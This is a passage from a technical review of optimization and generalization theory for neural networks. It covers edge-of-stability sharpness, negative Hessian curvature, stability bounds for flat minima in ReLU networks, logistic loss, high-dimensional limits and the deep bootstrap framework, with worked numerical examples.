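Halving the batch size roughly doubles σ² and therefore the gap. Liao and colleagues found that the formula agreed with measurements on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. With mini-batches, it is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient that reaches 2/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that momentum splits this behaviour into two regimes, depending on batch size.

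Not every training run reaches the edge of stability. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps with ten optimizers and step sizes from 10^(−7) up to about 1. At the smallest step sizes, training followed the gradient flow with every optimizer and the sharpness fell, but the loss hardly changed because so little training took place. At intermediate step sizes, the loss dropped quickly and the sharpness rose without reaching the threshold. The sharpness settled at a level inversely proportional to the step size only when the step size was large. The small-step assumption is therefore realistic for some runs that learn well, though usually not for the fastest ones.

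Similar behaviour appears in language models, which are trained with adaptive optimizers and changing step sizes. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) replaced the sharpness with 2/η_c, which takes less computation. Here η_c is the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss, and finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They computed this measure on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and found that it kept rising during training. In smaller transformers trained with the optimizer AdamW, the sharpness, rescaled to account for the optimizer, fell as the step size warmed up, stayed at the stability threshold while the step size was constant, and rose again when the step size decayed.

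The proofs described earlier require the loss to fall at every step, which it no longer does at the edge of stability. The generalization bound would also become weak. It equals 4x(1 + x) times the average training loss, where x = eρηT/n. At the edge, ρ is at least 2/η, so x is at least 2eT/n. For 10,000 full-batch steps on 50,000 examples, the bound would be at least nine times the average training loss, whatever the step size. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves that gradient descent can converge while the sharpness stays very close to 2/η, but a convergence proof does not bound the risk.

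### How negative is the curvature?

The theorems require the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue to have magnitude at most of order 1/(ηT), which is 0.01 when ηT = 100. Richards and Rabbat cite earlier experiments in which the negative eigenvalues shrank in magnitude during training. This is expected, because the negative part of the Hessian is proportional to the residuals, which training reduces.

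The few measurements on large models are less favourable. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of an open-weight OpenAI language model with 120 billion weights and found "extremely large negative eigenvalues". They call the result only indicative. They used short passages from the WikiText-2 dataset and ten steps of an iterative eigenvalue method, and they do not know what data OpenAI trained the model on. The Hessian can have large negative eigenvalues on text the model never fitted, even if it has few on the training loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) also found negative eigenvalues, in a model with 70 million weights, and shifted the whole spectrum upwards to remove them. Neither measurement tracks the eigenvalues through training or compares them with 1/(ηT), so neither directly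 tests the assumption.

Width helps in a two-layer network because each hidden unit has its own separate block of second derivatives. Granziol and Juarev tested a coarser separation, between layers, in a transformer with 0.6 billion weights and 28 layers. They multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector, then repeated the calculation without the interactions between layers. On average, the error was 94 per cent of the size of the correct answer. This shows that the two-layer calculation cannot simply be repeated layer by layer. It does not show that the negative curvature is large, because the full Hessian includes the nonnegative part.

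### What a network loses if its weights stay near the start

In the infinitely wide limit with kernel scaling, the Hessian hardly changes during training, so the sharpness cannot rise. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness rose less in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks, the conditions closest to those in the theorems. The 350-fold rise in VGG is therefore strong evidence that its gradients change a lot. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness dropped at the end of training because the loss has little curvature where predictions are confident, but the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel kept rising.

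Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, and staying near it can be useful. Kalra and colleagues found that models did better on general knowledge questions when the step size was small enough to keep them in the region where their pre-training loss is low, but did better on school mathematics problems when they left that region.

A network with a fixed kernel does not learn features, because its hidden units respond to almost the same patterns after training as before. With the twin initialization, its prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on the inputs but not on the labels. The method therefore cannot use the labels to find where the regression function bends and fit it in more detail there.

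Even with one input, a network in the kernel regime can have a larger error than the best possible method. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report this for functions whose slope changes by a bounded total amount, such as a line with a few sharp bends. With n examples, every method that is linear in the labels, including a network in the kernel regime, has a worst-case squared error of at least order n^(−2/3), while the best possible rate is n^(−4/5). With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these are 0.0022 and 0.0006.

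### A risk bound that comes from the step size

Qiao and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can do better than the kernel rate if it settles at a suitable solution. Their argument uses the large steps that the other proofs exclude. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η is stable only if the sharpness is at most 2/η. With a large step size, it therefore cannot settle stably at sharp minima, and for a two-layer ReLU network with a one-dimensional input, flat minima represent simple functions.

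The proof starts from the two parts of the Hessian. Suppose the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, with x_max at least 1. The largest eigenvalue of the nonnegative part is at least 1 + 2∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx, where f″ measures how much the slope of f changes and g is a weight that depends on the positions of the training inputs. The part with the residuals can lower the sharpness by at most 2x_max√(2L_S). Since the sharpness is at most 2/η,

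∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max √(2L_S)

For x_max = 1 and a training loss of 0.1, the right-hand side is 19.9 at η = 0.05 and 1.9 at η = 0.5, so the larger step size forces a much smoother function. The right-hand side does not depend on the network's width.

The weight g is large in the middle of the data and close to zero at the ends. For inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], it is about 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. A bend at x = 0.9 therefore counts about 800 times less than one at x = 0, and the theorems cover only an interval strictly inside the range of the data.

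On such an interval, Qiao and colleagues prove that the generalization gap of every stable solution is at most of order n^(−2/5), up to logarithms. The squared distance from the regression function is at most of order n^(−4/5) if the network's training loss on that interval is no higher than the regression function's, the weights are bounded, and the regression function's slope changes by no more than the step size allows. The bound on the squared distance contains a factor of up to η^(−2/5), where η is the step size, so doubling the step size lowers the bound by at most 24 per cent. If the step size is too large, no stable solution is close to the regression function and the error rises again.

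A large step size η also prevents the network from fitting noise. For evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise, any function that passes through all n labels has a weighted slope change of order n². Gradient descent cannot settle at such a function unless η is at most of order 1/n², however wide the network is.

The stability theory relies on early stopping to prevent overfitting. In Qiao and colleagues' theorem, the step size alone prevents it, the number of steps does not appear, and the weights of both layers may move arbitrarily far. However, the theorem does not establish whether gradient descent reaches a stable solution with a low enough training loss. They checked this condition only numerically, and it held over a wide range of step sizes.

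### Logistic loss and more than one input

Qiao and Wang (December 2025) show in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that flatness is a less reliable guide to generalization under logistic loss. The logistic loss is almost flat where a prediction is very confident. For any labels on n training examples, they construct a network that gives every example a score of size γ with the correct sign and has sharpness of at most order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With 1,000 examples and γ = 30, that is about 0.000003, ignoring constants. If the labels are noisy, this network overfits badly but is still flat enough to be stable at any ordinary step size.

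Their positive result therefore needs more assumptions. The excess risk must already go to zero at some rate, however slow. Under the training-loss condition below, this holds if the norm of the weights grows more slowly than n. Flatness then improves the rate to n^(−2/5), but only between the outermost regions where the true class is uncertain, for example where its probability is between 18 and 82 per cent. As before, the network must fit the examples there at least as well as the true function does. In experiments with 80 to 400 examples, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at the overconfident solutions, especially with more examples, but no theorem rules them out.

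The guarantee weakens rapidly as the input dimension d grows. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) study squared loss with inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball. They prove that the generalization gap of stable solutions is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), and that for some distributions it is at least of order n^(−2/(d+1)). When d = 20, halving the lower bound takes about 1,400 times as many examples. By contrast, networks with small weights, which weight decay favours, have a gap of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

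The cause is that the constraint is weak near the edge of the data. In d dimensions, the constraint weights a unit whose kink lies at distance t from the centre of a ball of radius 1 by a factor of order (1 − t)^(d+2). In high dimensions, most of the data lie near the surface; in ten dimensions, 65 per cent of the ball's volume is within 0.1 of it. A unit with large weights can therefore fit a few examples near the surface while hardly affecting the sharpness.

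Liang and colleagues observed this in a network with 2,048 units, trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, the sharpness oscillated around 2/η ≈ 2.2, each unit was active on at most 10 per cent of the examples, and the mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the variance of the noise. With a small step size and weight decay, the error was about 0.055. So a large step size on its own does not explain good generalization in high dimensions, at least for data of this shape. Even with one input, the bound weakens to n^(−4/11) when it covers the whole range of the data.

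### Measuring the error terms

Held-out data give an estimate of a trained network's generalization error, but the optimization and approximation errors depend on the unknown comparator. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2021) therefore proposed splitting test error into two parts that experiments can measure. They train the same network twice for the same number of steps, once reusing a fixed sample and once drawing fresh examples at every step. The first run's test error is then split into the second run's test error and the gap between the two.

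The one-weight example shows how the two runs compare when the fresh run uses ten new examples at every step.

| Steps | Excess risk, same ten examples | Excess risk, fresh examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.208 | 0.181 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.146 | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 0.198 | 0.011 | 0.187 |

The gap is small at first and later accounts for almost all of the excess risk, because the labels here are very noisy.

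Nakkiran and colleagues found a more favourable pattern in image classification. Using millions of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, they trained one network on fresh images throughout and another on a reused set of 50,000. The test errors stayed close until the second network had nearly fitted its training images. Convolutional networks had lower test errors than fully connected ones mainly because they learned faster on fresh data. For these networks and this data, reusing examples raised the test error only slightly for most of training, although a stability bound that grows in proportion to the horizon would suggest a steady increase. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2022) later proved that kernel methods can also have a stage of training in which the two test errors remain close although the training error on the reused sample is already much lower.

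Single-pass training uses each example once, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. Richards and Rabbat note that risk guarantees then follow from optimization theory alone. The loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is also an unbiased estimate of the current population risk, so the training curve has no generalization gap. The pre-training of large language models comes close to this setting, with repeated passages as the main exception. OLMo-2, for example, was trained on four trillion tokens.

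But the error from having finite data remains. Suppose stochastic gradient descent makes one pass over the ten examples in the one-weight problem with step sizes 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The weight ends at the average label, which is also where full gradient descent converges. The excess risk is again 0.200, and the loss on the ten examples, measured after the pass, is 0.400 below the population risk.
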